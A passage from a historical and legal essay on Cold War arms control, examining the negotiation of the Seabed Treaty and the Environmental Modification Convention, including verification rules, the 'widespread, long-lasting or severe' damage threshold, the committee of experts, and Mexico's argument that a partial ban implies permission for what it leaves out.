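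On 18 February Myrdal proposed an informal working group in which the two powers would meet every delegation that had submitted a paper. The committee would see the treaty again only when the group had agreed on a text. She wanted the other delegations to negotiate the treaty instead of only commenting on it. The seabed talks support the thesis of *The Game of Disarmament* on scope, because the two powers did not agree to ban any additional category of weapon, but they made more concessions on other matters.

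### Inspection and the rights of coastal states

Canada concentrated on verification. Its delegate, George Ignatieff, introduced working paper CCD/270 on 9 October 1969, two days after the joint draft appeared. The draft gave each party a "right to verify" but hardly explained how to exercise it. Ignatieff wanted parties to begin with observation and consultation. If these failed, they could seek access to the suspicious object and appeal to the Security Council. States without deep-sea technology could ask another country or the UN Secretary-General for help. Coastal states would receive notice before any inspection on their continental shelf, the shallower seabed whose resources belong to them.

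India asked how anyone could verify anything if a nuclear power did not have to disclose its activities or let others into its installations. Pakistan said the verification procedure gave the two superpowers a secure system but had very limited value for most other countries, which lacked the equipment. That autumn, Brazil's delegate reminded the First Committee of the UN General Assembly that Brazil had circulated a paper on control in August and another on settling disputes in September.

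Leonard replied that entering an installation at great depth would be difficult, dangerous and expensive, and also unnecessary because any deployment large enough to matter would be conspicuous. Both arguments were reasonable, but the Joint Chiefs had given another reason in private. They wrote that without an inspection article the United States could better avoid "being pressured to reveal the locations and purposes of all underwater installations". Ware acknowledged that the Defense Department was reversing its long-held view that every arms control agreement should include inspection, but he attributed the change to the practical difficulty.

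Kruzel argued in his review of Myrdal's book that Soviet secrecy did much to keep treaties narrow. But in the seabed negotiations, the Soviet Union offered open inspection and the United States refused it. The Soviets risked little by making the offer, since they had so little to show, and they soon agreed that there would be no right of access. Even so, American secrecy was partly why the inspection rules were weak.

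### What the critics obtained

The other states changed this treaty more than they had changed Article IV. The two powers revised their joint draft three times. Roshchin, the Soviet delegate, credited Canada, Brazil and Mexico with the most detailed proposals on verification, and much of what they wanted went into Article III.

Under that article, a party may observe another's activities on the seabed beyond the 12-mile zone, as long as it does not interfere. If it still has reasonable doubts, the two states consult. If the doubts persist, it notifies all the other parties, and those concerned cooperate on further procedures "as may be agreed", which can include inspection. Countries in the region may take part. If nobody can identify an object's owner, the inquiring state may inspect it after inviting the others to join. A party may also complain to the Security Council. It can verify compliance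 alone, with another state's help or through international procedures within the United Nations.

This is much more specific than the first draft, but the words "as may be agreed" let the suspected state veto inspection of anything it admits to owning. The critics had wanted a procedure that would work without that state's cooperation.

They also obtained most of Sweden's article on further negotiations. Leonard told the committee on 23 April 1970 that the preamble already went far enough, but the final treaty contains a binding commitment in Article V. Its wording is weaker than Sweden's because it requires the parties to negotiate on measures "for the prevention of an arms race on the sea-bed" rather than on a more comprehensive ban on military use. Edelstam had warned against the term "arms race" the previous October, because people often used it only for competition in additional armaments,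 or even only in new types of weapon.

The conference to review the treaty after five years was a smaller victory. The United States had included one in its draft of May 1969, then agreed to drop it while preparing the joint draft with the Soviet Union. Canada, Pakistan and others asked for it to be restored. They also got rid of a rule that would have let any nuclear-armed party block an amendment, though an amendment still binds only the states that accept it. Article IX preserves obligations under treaties on nuclear-free zones, which mattered to Mexico because of the Treaty of Tlatelolco.

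The critics did not obtain a ban on any conventional weapon, a right to enter installations, or an end to the exemption near the shore. On the third test, influence, they did better than Mexico's phrase about "merely cosmetic" changes suggests, but the only obligation the superpowers accepted that could have restricted more of their own weapons was to continue negotiating.

The General Assembly approved the treaty on 7 December 1970 by 104 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. El Salvador and Peru voted against, and Ecuador and France abstained. El Salvador, Peru and Ecuador claimed waters 200 miles wide, so the treaty's 12-mile boundary probably troubled them more than its narrow scope. None of the governments that had asked the Geneva committee for a wider ban voted against the treaty or abstained.

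### The time it took

The complaint about diverted effort had a stronger basis for the Seabed Treaty than for the Outer Space Treaty, which a different committee had negotiated. An American study in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1969–1972*, notes that the agenda for Geneva gave priority to a complete test ban and a halt to making fissile material for weapons, and listed the seabed under "Other Collateral Measures". But on 12 March, Smith (1969) told Henry Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that the seabed was the only item that "appears to be negotiable".

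One delegate told the UN General Assembly's First Committee that the Geneva committee had spent most of its session on the seabed and had ignored or barely touched the nuclear disarmament that the Non-Proliferation Treaty required. Tanzania similarly complained there that the emphasis had shifted from disarmament itself to the spread of armaments.

The seabed treaty did not necessarily displace a test ban. Sweden had put forward a draft test ban that spring, and on the day Fisher presented the American seabed draft, Italy's delegate explained why he expected no early agreement on a test ban. Governments could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground explosions, and Italy would not accept a treaty that ruled out all on-site inspection. The committee turned to the seabed largely because the two powers were willing to negotiate about it. Critics could fairly object that this let the powers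 choose the subject.

### Stopping an arms race before it starts

The best defence of the treaty is that states find it easier to give up weapons they have not yet built. Nixon said in March 1969 that a seabed agreement, like those on Antarctica and outer space, would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start". Fisher told the committee in May that agreement might become impossible once deployments had begun, and Roshchin made much the same argument in October. Once a weapon exists, it has a budget, a military service that depends on it and a place in war plans. By this reasoning, the critics were wrong to count the lack of any seabed programme in 1968 against the treaty, because it made agreement easier.

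The argument for banning weapons before states deploy them has considerable force. Rusk had also feared that each side would spend heavily on seabed missiles without becoming any safer, and a treaty could spare both from having to prepare in case the other did. But as the Mongolian delegate saw, the same argument gave states just as much reason to ban conventional missiles and other new weapons from the seabed. The United States could reply that its listening devices were already there and that nobody could verify a ban on everything. That justified exempting surveillance but not every conventional weapon, although conventional weapons would have been harder to check for than large nuclear installations.

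When the parties met in Geneva in June 1977 to review the treaty, they reported no violations, and no state had needed the complaints procedure. Britain's delegate said the treaty was largely why the 1960s fears of nuclear missiles on the ocean floor had not come true. That is hard to establish, since the Pentagon had no plans for such missiles even before the negotiations. The Netherlands said most countries lacked the means to detect a violation and relied on the great powers to tell them.

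The promised negotiations had not taken place, and Romania said the parties had failed to honour Article V. The American delegate answered that an arms race on the seabed was unlikely, so further talks on it were "not justified at the present time". Sweden's original wording would have made this answer much harder to give, because a duty to seek a more comprehensive prohibition applies whether or not a race is under way.

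Canada and Japan shared the United States' reluctance. Canada, which had once drawn up a list of conventional weapons to prohibit, now thought demilitarization no more feasible or desirable than it had been in 1969. Japan considered it unrealistic to ban defensive equipment such as sonar for detecting submarines. Iran, however, still wanted the conference to examine conventional weapons and the military use of continental shelves by foreign states. The conference asked the Geneva committee to "proceed promptly" with considering further measures. Review conferences in 1983 and 1989 again found the treaty effective, and the parties agreed in 1989 not to meet again before 1996. They have not held another review conference, and no further treaty on seabed weapons has followed.

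Military interest in the seabed has grown. After ships damaged several cables in the Baltic, NATO launched Baltic Sentry in January 2025 to protect underwater infrastructure. That December Britain announced Atlantic Bastion, a programme that combines sensors and uncrewed vessels with warships and aircraft to find Russian submarines. The Seabed Treaty does not restrict attacks on cables or the sensors governments use to guard against them.

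Russia's newer nuclear weapons come closer to what the treaty bans. President Putin announced in October 2025 that Russia had tested Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead. Russia could argue from Leonard's 1969 statement that Poseidon would be lawful even when resting on the seabed, because it can travel through the water. The Russian press has described a ballistic missile called Skif that would wait on the seabed for an order to launch. The treaty would forbid Skif in the open ocean, but Russia could lawfully place it within 12 miles of its own coast.

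## The Environmental Modification Convention and its damage threshold

The Environmental Modification Convention forbids states to use natural processes such as rainfall as weapons against one another if the effects reach a certain level. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to the Geneva committee on 21 August 1975. The General Assembly approved a revised text in December 1976, and the convention took effect on 5 October 1978.

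The Outer Space and Seabed Treaties ban some kinds of weapons but not others. The Environmental Modification Convention instead has a threshold clause, so the same technique can be lawful or unlawful depending on how much harm it does. Other delegations argued about this clause throughout the 1976 session without changing its wording.

### What Article I forbids

Article I forbids parties to destroy, damage or injure one another through military or other hostile use of environmental modification techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". Article II defines such a technique as one that changes the Earth or outer space through "the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". An army that clears fog from its own airfield does not break the rule, because it is not using the weather to harm anyone.

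The convention does not say how large an area "widespread" effects must cover. The Geneva committee dealt with that in the Understandings, the agreed interpretations that it sent to the General Assembly with the convention. The United Nations report on the committee's 1976 session gives these definitions:

- Widespread effects cover an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres.
- Long-lasting effects last for months, or about a season.
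- Severe effects involve serious or significant disruption or harm, whether to people's lives, to natural or economic resources, or to other assets.

Because Article I joins the three words with "or", any one of them is enough. The Geneva Protocol of 1977 on the protection of victims of armed conflict uses a very similar phrase but joins its terms with "and", so damage must be widespread, long-term and severe. Its negotiators took "long-term" to mean a decade or more. If an attack ruined a thousand square kilometres of forest and the forest recovered in five years, the damage would meet the convention's threshold but not the Protocol's.

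The American delegation explained that the Protocol was meant to protect the environment from every kind of weapon, while the convention was meant to stop states from using the environment as a weapon. The committee also said that its definitions applied only to the convention, so nobody could use them to lower the Protocol's threshold.

Delegations disagreed about the status of the Understandings, which are not part of the convention. West Germany would have preferred the definitions in the treaty, and said it regarded them as an authentic interpretation. Pakistan had offered to accept the threshold clause if the definitions were precise and realistic, and complained that the committee had put them in a document of unclear status. Brazil found the definitions unsatisfactory. Governments and lawyers have still relied on the definitions ever since.

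### How the threshold applies to a flooded road

Suppose two parties to the convention are at war, and one seeds the clouds over the other's territory. Heavy rain floods 150 square kilometres, including a supply road, and the water drains away after three weeks. The flood is not widespread, because 150 square kilometres is less than several hundred. It is not long-lasting either, because three weeks is much shorter than a season. The attack therefore breaks Article I only if its effects are severe.

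If a flood caused by environmental modification drowns villagers or ruins a harvest, its effects are clearly severe. If it only turns a military track through empty forest to mud, the attacker can say it did no serious harm. The victim can answer that the road is an economic resource and that losing it for three weeks in wartime is a significant disruption. The Understandings give no figure to settle this. Mexico warned in 1976 that judging such effects would always involve a large subjective element.

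The attacker would have a weaker defense if it kept making rain. The American delegation explained that damage could count as widespread if it built up from operations over months or years, as long as the whole area suffered at about the same time. A season of rainmaking along a network of roads could therefore pass the threshold even if no single flood did.

A separate Understanding on Article II lists phenomena that states might cause by modifying the environment, from earthquakes and tsunamis to changes in weather patterns, including clouds and precipitation. According to this Understanding, producing these phenomena for hostile purposes would cause, or could reasonably be expected to cause, harm above the threshold. On that reading, the attack on the road is illegal even if the flood is small.

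The American delegate, Joseph Martin, confirmed this reading on the last day of the session, when he said that hostile use of a technique to produce anything on the list would violate Article I (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Twenty-Seventh Meeting*, 1976). But earlier in the session his delegation had named rainmaking as a technique that might not reasonably be expected to have such large effects. The two statements are hard to reconcile. The victim of the flood probably has the better case, since the later statement follows the Understanding's wording, but the attacker could still argue that one wet month is not a change in "weather patterns".

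### Where the threshold came from

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Laos and neighbouring parts of Indochina, hoping to lengthen the rainy season and make North Vietnamese supply routes impassable. The effect seems to have been slight. After *The New York Times* reported the operation in July 1972, Senator Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island pressed for a treaty against environmental warfare, and the Senate adopted his resolution a year later.

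The Defense Department resisted a broad ban. Juda notes that it had led the American effort at the 1972 Stockholm environment conference to weaken a recommendation on activities that affect the climate. He compares its attitude with that of General Wheeler, who had wanted to keep the option of putting weapons on the seabed. In 1974 the department insisted that any treaty cover only long-lasting, widespread or severe effects, apparently because it wanted to remain free to make rain or fog for tactical purposes. That July, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the United States could not agree to a total ban.

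Gromyko took the subject to the United Nations in August 1974, which surprised and annoyed the Americans. That autumn the Soviet Union presented a draft convention that differed a good deal from the joint draft of the following year.

| | Soviet draft, 1974 | Joint draft, 1975 | Convention, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage threshold | None | "Widespread, long-lasting or severe" | The same words, with Understandings |
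| Developing or preparing techniques | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| States protected | All states | Parties only | Parties only |
| Review conferences | Yes | No | One after five years, then on request |

Speaking for Mexico in the General Assembly in December 1976, Marín Bosch read out the Soviet Article I and called it "categorical and unequivocal" (United Nations, *96th Plenary Meeting*, 1976). It was certainly broader, since it would have forbidden states to develop these techniques or ever use them. But it applied to purposes "incompatible with the maintenance of international security, human well-being and health", which is also open to interpretation. It is also unclear how anyone could have checked a ban on developing techniques that farmers and weather services wanted too.

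The threshold was almost certainly an American condition, judging by the Pentagon's position in 1974 and the Soviet explanation that the narrower text harmonized the two powers' views. By Marín Bosch's account, one of the two powers indicated from the start that Article I was not negotiable, and the other supported it without reservation, even though its own proposal for a total ban had already won general support in the Assembly. Much the same had happened with the Seabed Treaty.

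The Americans took some time to decide how high the threshold should be. In January 1976 Thomas Davies, assistant director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a Senate subcommittee that "long-lasting" meant perhaps a week. By April the official American interpretation was a period of months, or about a season. The three-week flood in the example would have been illegal under the January interpretation. Pell, who had wanted a much more complete ban, criticised the exemption for smaller effects and wrote to the agency's director, Fred Iklé, in January.

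The definition of "severe", by contrast, became easier to meet. In April, Martin spoke of "very serious damage or injury to persons or property", but the final Understanding requires only serious or significant disruption or harm. This was probably the most useful change to the threshold in the negotiations, because a small but deadly attack could meet only the severity test.

The critics have a strong case that neither power much wanted what the convention forbids. It banned directing tsunamis at an enemy and changing ocean currents, but nobody knew how to do either. The American armed forces did know how to seed clouds, and the threshold clause still allowed at least some of this. American officials doubted that weather weapons were worth much, so they did not see giving up even larger operations as a great sacrifice.

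There is still a reason to forbid weapons that do not yet exist. The American delegation acknowledged that some of the listed techniques were only theoretically possible, but said it was important to ban their use before anyone perfected them. West Germany replied that the list should contain techniques that serious scientists thought feasible in the foreseeable future. It doubted that earthquakes or changes in the ozone layer qualified. It also asked to add the diversion of rivers, which states could already carry out, but the final list does not mention rivers.

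### What the other delegations wanted

Mexico and Argentina asked the committee to delete the threshold clause. Mexico feared that the clause would legitimize attacks below the limit, and reworded Article I as a permission to show how. Argentina found the clause unclear and doubted that the convention would provide the protection its sponsors claimed. Egypt said it would also prefer deletion but did not want to block an agreement.

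The Netherlands, Iran, Yugoslavia and Pakistan preferred a wider ban but did not make it a condition of their support. The Dutch thought a total ban would be a more meaningful arms control measure, and Yugoslavia wanted to forbid techniques that caused any kind of damage. Romania, although a Soviet ally, wanted the parties to commit themselves to extending the ban later and, in the meantime, to refrain from using the techniques under negotiation.

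Sweden, Japan and Britain focused on getting clearer definitions. Britain accepted the need for a threshold but suggested defining it in an annex. West Germany, Italy and Australia took similar positions. These governments could reasonably claim some success, since the joint draft contained no figures and the committee eventually agreed on some.

The United States defended the clause as a way to prevent friction over trivial issues and avoid accusations that nobody could prove. India, a leading nonaligned state, agreed that the clause would keep trivial matters from arising. The Soviet Union said that widespread, long-lasting or severe effects were the main danger and therefore the proper subject of the treaty. Mongolia added that the definition needed some limit because so little research existed.

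Several delegations responded to the American explanation for the threshold. Argentina pointed out that Article I already covered only techniques used as a means of destruction, damage or injury, so harmless activities were exempt without a threshold. It saw no reason to expect more trivial complaints than under the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no such clause. The Dutch thought a good complaints procedure would deal with trivial complaints. Iran accepted that the American explanation was logical, but expected the clause itself to cause controversy.

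The critics had the stronger argument. A government could easily blame an enemy for a natural storm, and a threshold excludes the smallest of these disputes but does little to solve the problem of proof. A state must show that its enemy caused a flood whether the water covers 50 square kilometres or 500, and under the convention it must also establish the extent, duration or severity of the damage. The defence also seems less convincing given that the Pentagon wanted to keep making rain and fog.

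India's support nevertheless weakens the claim that the two superpowers imposed the text on everyone else. India also opposed a ban on preparations and accepted that the convention should protect only its parties. Martin said he doubted that the committee could have finished that summer if the Indian ambassador, Mishra, had not led it in solving several of its most complex problems. India had demanded a much wider Outer Space Treaty ten years earlier, so it was not a habitual defender of joint drafts.

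### What the critics won and lost

The committee set up a working group open to all its members, which met 29 times between 2 July and 1 September. Mexico had been asking for such a group. The two powers accepted many amendments there, and other states obtained several things the joint draft had lacked.

The convention provided for a consultative committee of experts to establish the facts when a party suspects a violation. It also called for a review conference five years after it took effect, which was to examine in particular whether Article I was working. Developing countries gained a right to join in exchanging information about peaceful uses of environmental modification. States able to do so must also contribute to international cooperation on preserving and improving the environment, taking into account the needs of poorer regions.

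Other countries also won smaller changes. At Argentina's suggestion, the preamble's stated aim became eliminating the dangers of environmental warfare instead of limiting them. The UN Secretary-General became the depositary, the official who keeps the treaty and its records, as Australia had proposed. The list of phenomena moved from Article II to the Understandings after the Netherlands and Sweden objected that it might appear restrictive.

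Mexico dismissed these changes as cosmetic, but two of them, the committee of experts and the review conferences, gave ordinary parties procedures they could start themselves. The provisions on peaceful use were weaker. The Soviet delegate, Viktor Likhachev, explained in the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Twenty-Sixth Meeting* (1976) that the negotiators had rejected specific obligations to cooperate, because the convention was about hostile uses.

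None of the changes restricted what the two powers could do to an enemy below the threshold. Argentina's delegate, Berasategui, raised this objection on the last day. He listed the improvements to the preamble and four articles or annexes and thanked the delegations that had helped, but said the same spirit of compromise had been missing from Articles I and II. He thought the scope of a prohibition was the essential part of any disarmament agreement, so Argentina refused to accept the draft.

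Negotiators did not restore the ban on preparing for environmental warfare either. The Netherlands proposed it, pointing out that the Soviet draft of 1974 had included it, and even Hungary called it desirable. The United States considered a ban on research and development unrealistic and offered to exchange information instead. Canada argued that the same techniques had peaceful and military uses, and India said that negotiators had found such bans impracticable in other agreements. These were serious objections, at least to a ban on research. A ban on training armies for environmental attacks would have been easier. East Germany claimed that the words "military use" already forbade such training, but the Soviet Union said that manoeuvres remained lawful.

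The Netherlands, Iran, Japan, Egypt, Yugoslavia and Mexico also tried, unsuccessfully, to have parties refrain from environmental warfare against anyone, including countries outside the convention. The Soviet Union replied that non-parties would then enjoy the treaty's benefits while remaining free to attack its members, and would have no incentive to join. Canada and India found this persuasive. The argument about incentives is fair, but as a result the convention does not prohibit a party from causing an environmental disaster in a country that has not joined.

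Sweden, Japan, Egypt and Pakistan wanted the convention to ban threats of environmental warfare as well as its use. The United States and the Soviet Union replied that a state could not credibly threaten to use techniques it had renounced, and the final text does not mention threats.

### Complaints and the Security Council veto

Under the joint draft, a party that suspected a violation could consult the other state and then complain to the Security Council. The Council could investigate, but each of its five permanent members, including the two that had written the treaty, could veto an investigation. Sweden had already objected to the same arrangement in the Biological Weapons Convention, and Myrdal criticised it as discriminatory in *The Game of Disarmament*.

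Sweden said it would insist on a change and proposed that the Security Council treat a decision to investigate as a procedural matter, to which the veto does not apply. It also wanted a neutral body to establish the technical facts before a dispute became political. Romania remarked that any state could already take a complaint about hostile action to the Council under the UN Charter, so the joint draft added little.

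The Dutch pointed out that a government would hesitate to accuse another state without strong evidence, but in this field would hardly ever have it before an investigation. They proposed letting the Secretary-General investigate with the help of experts. A committee of perhaps 10 or 15 parties would receive complaints and decide by majority what to do with the results. West Germany suggested a separate fact-finding body outside the United Nations.

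The Soviet Union rejected the Dutch proposal, arguing that the Secretary-General was an administrator and the disputes would be partly political. Britain also thought the Dutch plan was too ambitious, but supported an intermediate body that would report facts without passing judgment. Iran doubted that any system would work unless states accepted decisions by majority vote.

The compromise resembles the British suggestion. Any party may ask the Secretary-General to convene the committee of experts, and he must do so within a month. Each party may appoint an expert, and the experts may request information from governments and international organizations. They send a summary of their factual findings to all the parties but may not vote on matters of substance. The complaining state can then decide whether to go to the Security Council.

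This was an improvement, because a permanent member cannot stop the experts from meeting or publishing what they find. Poland thought the arrangement might serve as a precedent for other treaties. But Italy's delegate called the committee "basically weak" and did not expect its work to have any practical effect on the Council.

If a permanent member had flooded the road in the earlier example, the victim could have put the facts before every other party. But the accused state could have vetoed an official investigation, and so prevented any decision that a violation had taken place. Without that decision, the other parties would have had no duty under the convention to assist the victim. Likhachev said openly that decisions on disputed cases must remain the prerogative of the Security Council. Sweden did not get the change it had insisted on, but said it generally agreed with the amended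 text.

### Mexico's rival resolution and the votes of 1976

Delegates continued the argument in the First Committee in New York that November. Mexico, with Argentina, Panama and Peru, submitted a resolution asking the Geneva committee to keep negotiating and report back in a year. Finland introduced a competing resolution that commended the convention and opened it for signature. The United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (1976) contains both texts and their later revisions.

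Romania asked the sponsors not to put either resolution to a vote. Its delegate objected to claims that the Geneva committee had agreed on the convention, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 39th Meeting* (1976). The committee worked by consensus, and several members had refused their consent. He thought treating the text as agreed would set a dangerous precedent.

Both sides made concessions. Finland's group accepted Nigeria's proposal to refer the convention to governments for their consideration, signature and ratification, instead of commending it. Mexico's group dropped its request for new negotiations and asked governments to study the text and send in their comments by 30 June 1977.

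The First Committee voted on 3 December. Mexico had submitted its resolution first, and committees normally vote on proposals in the order they receive them. India therefore moved to give Finland's resolution priority, and won by 59 votes to 31 with 30 abstentions. The committee then adopted Finland's resolution by 89 to 11, with 25 abstentions. Finland and India next moved to take no further action on Mexico's text. That motion passed much more narrowly, by 49 to 42 with 35 abstentions, and its opponents included Romania, France and Israel.

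Marín Bosch complained to the General Assembly a week later that the superpowers had used irregular manoeuvres and an intense campaign to get their way. He added the 35 abstentions to the 42 votes against the last motion and concluded that 77 delegations had been ready to support Mexico's resolution in some way. This overstates the support, since a government that abstains has not endorsed anything. Still, the figures suggest that many governments would have accepted another six months of study.

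He also asked why the two powers would not delete the threshold clause if, as they said, the convention would effectively prohibit environmental warfare. Likhachev had claimed in Geneva that Article I and its Understanding practically ruled out any hostile modification of the environment. If that was true, deleting the clause would have placed almost no further restrictions on the powers.

Bolivia, a sponsor of the successful resolution, defended the convention as imperfect but good. Its delegate argued that the parties could correct the defects through amendments and review conferences. He also took the list of phenomena to mean that any hostile use of them was presumed illegal, which would have made the threshold less important.

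The General Assembly approved the convention on 10 December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. Albania, Ecuador, Grenada, Kenya, Kuwait, Mexico, Panama and Zambia voted against it. Argentina, France, New Zealand, Pakistan and Peru were among those that abstained. The Netherlands, Iran, Yugoslavia, Egypt, Sweden and Romania voted in favour despite their criticisms.

Mexico was the only member of the Geneva committee to vote against the convention, but the convention still met much more resistance than the Seabed Treaty had. The large majority does not prove that governments liked the damage threshold, since those that wanted a wider ban could no longer vote for one.

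### The review conferences, herbicides and the Gulf War

The first review conference met in 1984 and left the threshold unchanged. Delegations disagreed about whether the convention covered existing techniques or only future ones, and did not settle the question. Romania had said in 1976 that it understood the review procedure to commit the parties to negotiate on techniques below the threshold, but no such negotiation followed.

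During the Gulf War of 1991, Iraqi forces set fire to hundreds of oil wells in Kuwait and released large amounts of oil into the sea. Argentina, by then a party to the convention, called this a clear case of the hostile environmental modification that the convention prohibits. But Iraq had signed the convention without ratifying it, so the ban did not bind Iraq. Many lawyers also doubted that setting fire to an oil well manipulates a natural process, however much damage the fire does.

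At their second review conference, in September 1992, the parties agreed that military use of herbicides violates the convention if it upsets a region's ecological balance and so causes another party harm above the threshold. They relied on a 1976 exchange in which Britain asked about herbicides and the United States replied that the convention would cover them in those circumstances.

The American answer committed Washington to little that was new. Juda records that in 1975 President Gerald Ford had already renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to control vegetation in and around American bases. This supports Marín Bosch's claim that the powers banned what they had already given up. But a president can withdraw a national policy much more easily than a treaty obligation, and the 1992 conclusion also applied the rule to the other parties.

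Only 32 of the 55 parties attended the conference, and they did not agree on whether the convention covered other simple methods, such as burning forests. Most commentators have thought it does not. They read the list of earthquakes, tsunamis and cyclones as a guide to what the negotiators meant, and conclude that the convention bans little except imaginary weapons.

A legal scholar challenged this view in 2024. She argued that the list gives examples that would always meet the threshold, not a definition, and that the committee expressly said it was not complete. The list also includes "an upset in the ecological balance of a region", which an army can cause with ordinary equipment. Spraying herbicides is also simple and does not release any force of nature against the enemy. If it counts as manipulating natural processes, there is no obvious reason to exclude fire or poison.

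The text and the 1992 decision strongly support this argument. It is weaker as an account of what the United States intended, because American officials had been thinking mainly of future techniques for changing the weather. The preamble also refers to "new means of warfare". Even on the wider reading, the convention would cover only deliberate attempts to change the environment, so it would not apply to a forest that burned by accident during a battle. The parties have not adopted the wider reading.

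If the Convention covered burning or poisoning the countryside, an army using those methods could fairly easily reach the threshold of several hundred square kilometres or a single season, which is hard to reach by rainmaking. The United States and the Soviet Union would then have accepted a much more useful ban than either had planned.

Eighty-nine states voted for the convention in the First Committee. In December 1976 Marín Bosch said that time would tell whether as many would ratify it. By 2024 it had 78 parties, even though many new states had formed since the vote. The United States, Russia, China, India and Britain belong to it. Argentina, Pakistan and Kuwait eventually joined too, but Mexico has not.

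No government is known to have used rainmaking as a weapon since the convention took effect. The treaty is hard to credit for much of this, since the American operation had ended years earlier and had achieved little. There is also no sign that the threshold encouraged armies to develop smaller weather weapons, which Mexico had feared it would.

The parties last met to review the convention in 1992. The UN Secretary-General asked them in 2013 whether they wanted another conference, but fewer than the required ten said yes, according to *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use*, a fact sheet the International Committee of the Red Cross published in May 2026.

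## Whether a partial ban permits what it leaves out

Article I of the Environmental Modification Convention forbids parties to use environmental modification techniques against one another when the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. Near the end of the 1976 session in Geneva, Mexico attacked this threshold by rewriting the article as a permission. In Mexico's version, each party "shall be entitled" to use the same techniques against another party, provided the effects stay below that level. According to the United Nations report on the session, Mexico considered the two versions legally equivalent.

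If Mexico was right, the superpowers' text, though presented as a ban, gave states permission to do whatever it left out. By the same reasoning, the earlier Seabed Treaty would entitle states to put conventional missiles on the ocean floor, and the 1963 test ban would entitle them to explode nuclear weapons underground. That November, Mexico added the practical argument that partial bans encourage governments to develop new weapons just outside them. This could be true even if the legal argument fails, since governments can exploit a gap in a treaty without having a legal right to do so.

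### Mexico's argument and the American reply

Argentina also said the threshold clause could make techniques below it legitimate. Pakistan pointed out that the convention already exempted peaceful uses, and could not understand why it should also permit hostile ones below a certain level. Sweden worried that readers might take Article III, which protects peaceful uses, to permit any use without a hostile purpose. Mexico also warned that because the committee was making law on a completely new subject, its choice could influence how international law developed.

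Mexico set out its case in working paper CCD/516, which it submitted on 1 September, two days before the session ended. It cited the paper on the last day, when it reserved its freedom to oppose the convention in New York. García Robles, then foreign minister, addressed the General Assembly on 4 October. Mexico sent the First Committee a working paper with the same title as CCD/516, along with the *Letter dated 15 November 1976 from the Permanent Representative of Mexico* (United Nations, 1976).

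The American delegate, Joseph Martin, had replied in the First Committee on 1 November. In his speech, printed in the Department of State Bulletin's *United States Discusses Disarmament Issues in U.N. General Assembly Debate* (1977), he set out to correct "a mistaken impression" held by at least one delegation. He said the convention "does not permit in any sense" the hostile use of these techniques to cause catastrophes such as earthquakes, tidal waves and hurricanes. He relied on the Understanding that treats such events as causing, or likely to cause, harm above the threshold, and said there could "simply be no dispute on this point."

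This was a good answer to Mexico's most alarming language. Mexico had spoken of legitimizing "monstrous" techniques, and it is hard to imagine a deliberate tsunami that would meet none of the three criteria. But Mexico's rewording was about attacks with effects below the threshold, and Martin did not say that the convention forbade all of those. He had come closest in September, when he told the Geneva committee that the low threshold would strongly inhibit any hostile use with effects anywhere near it. That is a reasonable prediction, since a commander who cannot control rainfall precisely would be wise to leave a margin. In making it, however, Martin conceded that some attacks are small enough to fall outside the ban.

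Martin's reply also depends on the Understandings, whose legal status is uncertain. *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), calls them an integral part of the convention, but also says they are part of the negotiating record and not incorporated into the convention. Under the Vienna Convention of 1969, which sets the rules for interpreting treaties, an interpreter must take account of an agreement that all the parties made when they concluded a treaty. Negotiating records have less weight and serve mainly to confirm a meaning or clear up an ambiguous one. A committee of 31 states agreed on the Understandings, and most of the convention's later parties were not members. A court would probably follow the Understandings anyway, because words such as "widespread" are so vague without them.

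The negotiators of the Environmental Modification Convention knew how to rule out inferences from silence, since they agreed that Article I could still apply to phenomena they left off their list. The 1963 test ban likewise states that its rule on explosions outside the three forbidden environments is "without prejudice" to a later treaty banning all tests, including those underground. The convention uses the same phrase in Article III, but only to preserve existing law on peaceful uses. It has no equivalent sentence about hostile uses below the threshold. Adding one would have met Mexico's legal objection without reducing the two powers' freedom under existing law.

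### The difference between a gap and a right

Mexico's rewording does not follow from Article I. If a sign at a bridge forbids lorries heavier than ten tonnes, the driver of a nine-tonne lorry can cross without breaking that rule. But the sign does not entitle him to cross when the police have closed the road, or to drive at any speed he likes.

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld gave lawyers terms for this distinction. A person has a liberty to do something if he has no duty to refrain from it. He has a right, in the strict sense, if someone else owes him a duty, such as a duty to let him do it. If no rule forbids an act, he has only a liberty to do it. Article I imposes a duty above the threshold and contains nothing about rights below it, whereas Mexico's word "entitled" suggests that the parties have agreed to tolerate smaller attacks.

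The two versions would work differently in the example of the flooded supply road. If the damage is not severe, the victim may be unable to rely on Article I, but it can still turn to other law. Under Mexico's version, the attacker could also argue in its defence that both states had specifically agreed to allow such attacks, and lawyers often apply a specific rule over a general one.

Several other rules would apply to the flood. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, so an aggressor would be acting unlawfully even if the flood were small. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks directed at civilians and attacks that would do them excessive harm. The 1977 Protocol on the victims of armed conflict protects the crops and drinking water that civilians need to survive. The ICRC describes this Protocol as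 an essential complement to the convention because the Protocol directly prohibits damage to the environment in war. For a small flood, however, the rules about civilians would be more useful, since the Protocol's threshold for environmental damage is higher than the convention's.

The law of war has long had a safeguard against the inference Mexico feared. The Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899, keeps people under the protection of custom, humanity and "the dictates of the public conscience" in cases a treaty does not cover. The governments that adopted it knew they had left gaps in the treaty and did not want commanders to treat the gaps as permission. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon illegal by itself, but it at least rules out the argument that an incomplete treaty has replaced every other restraint.

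These rules still do not ban every attack. A state that floods an empty military road in self-defense and harms no civilians probably breaks no law. Mexico was nearly right about that case, though "entitled" was too strong.

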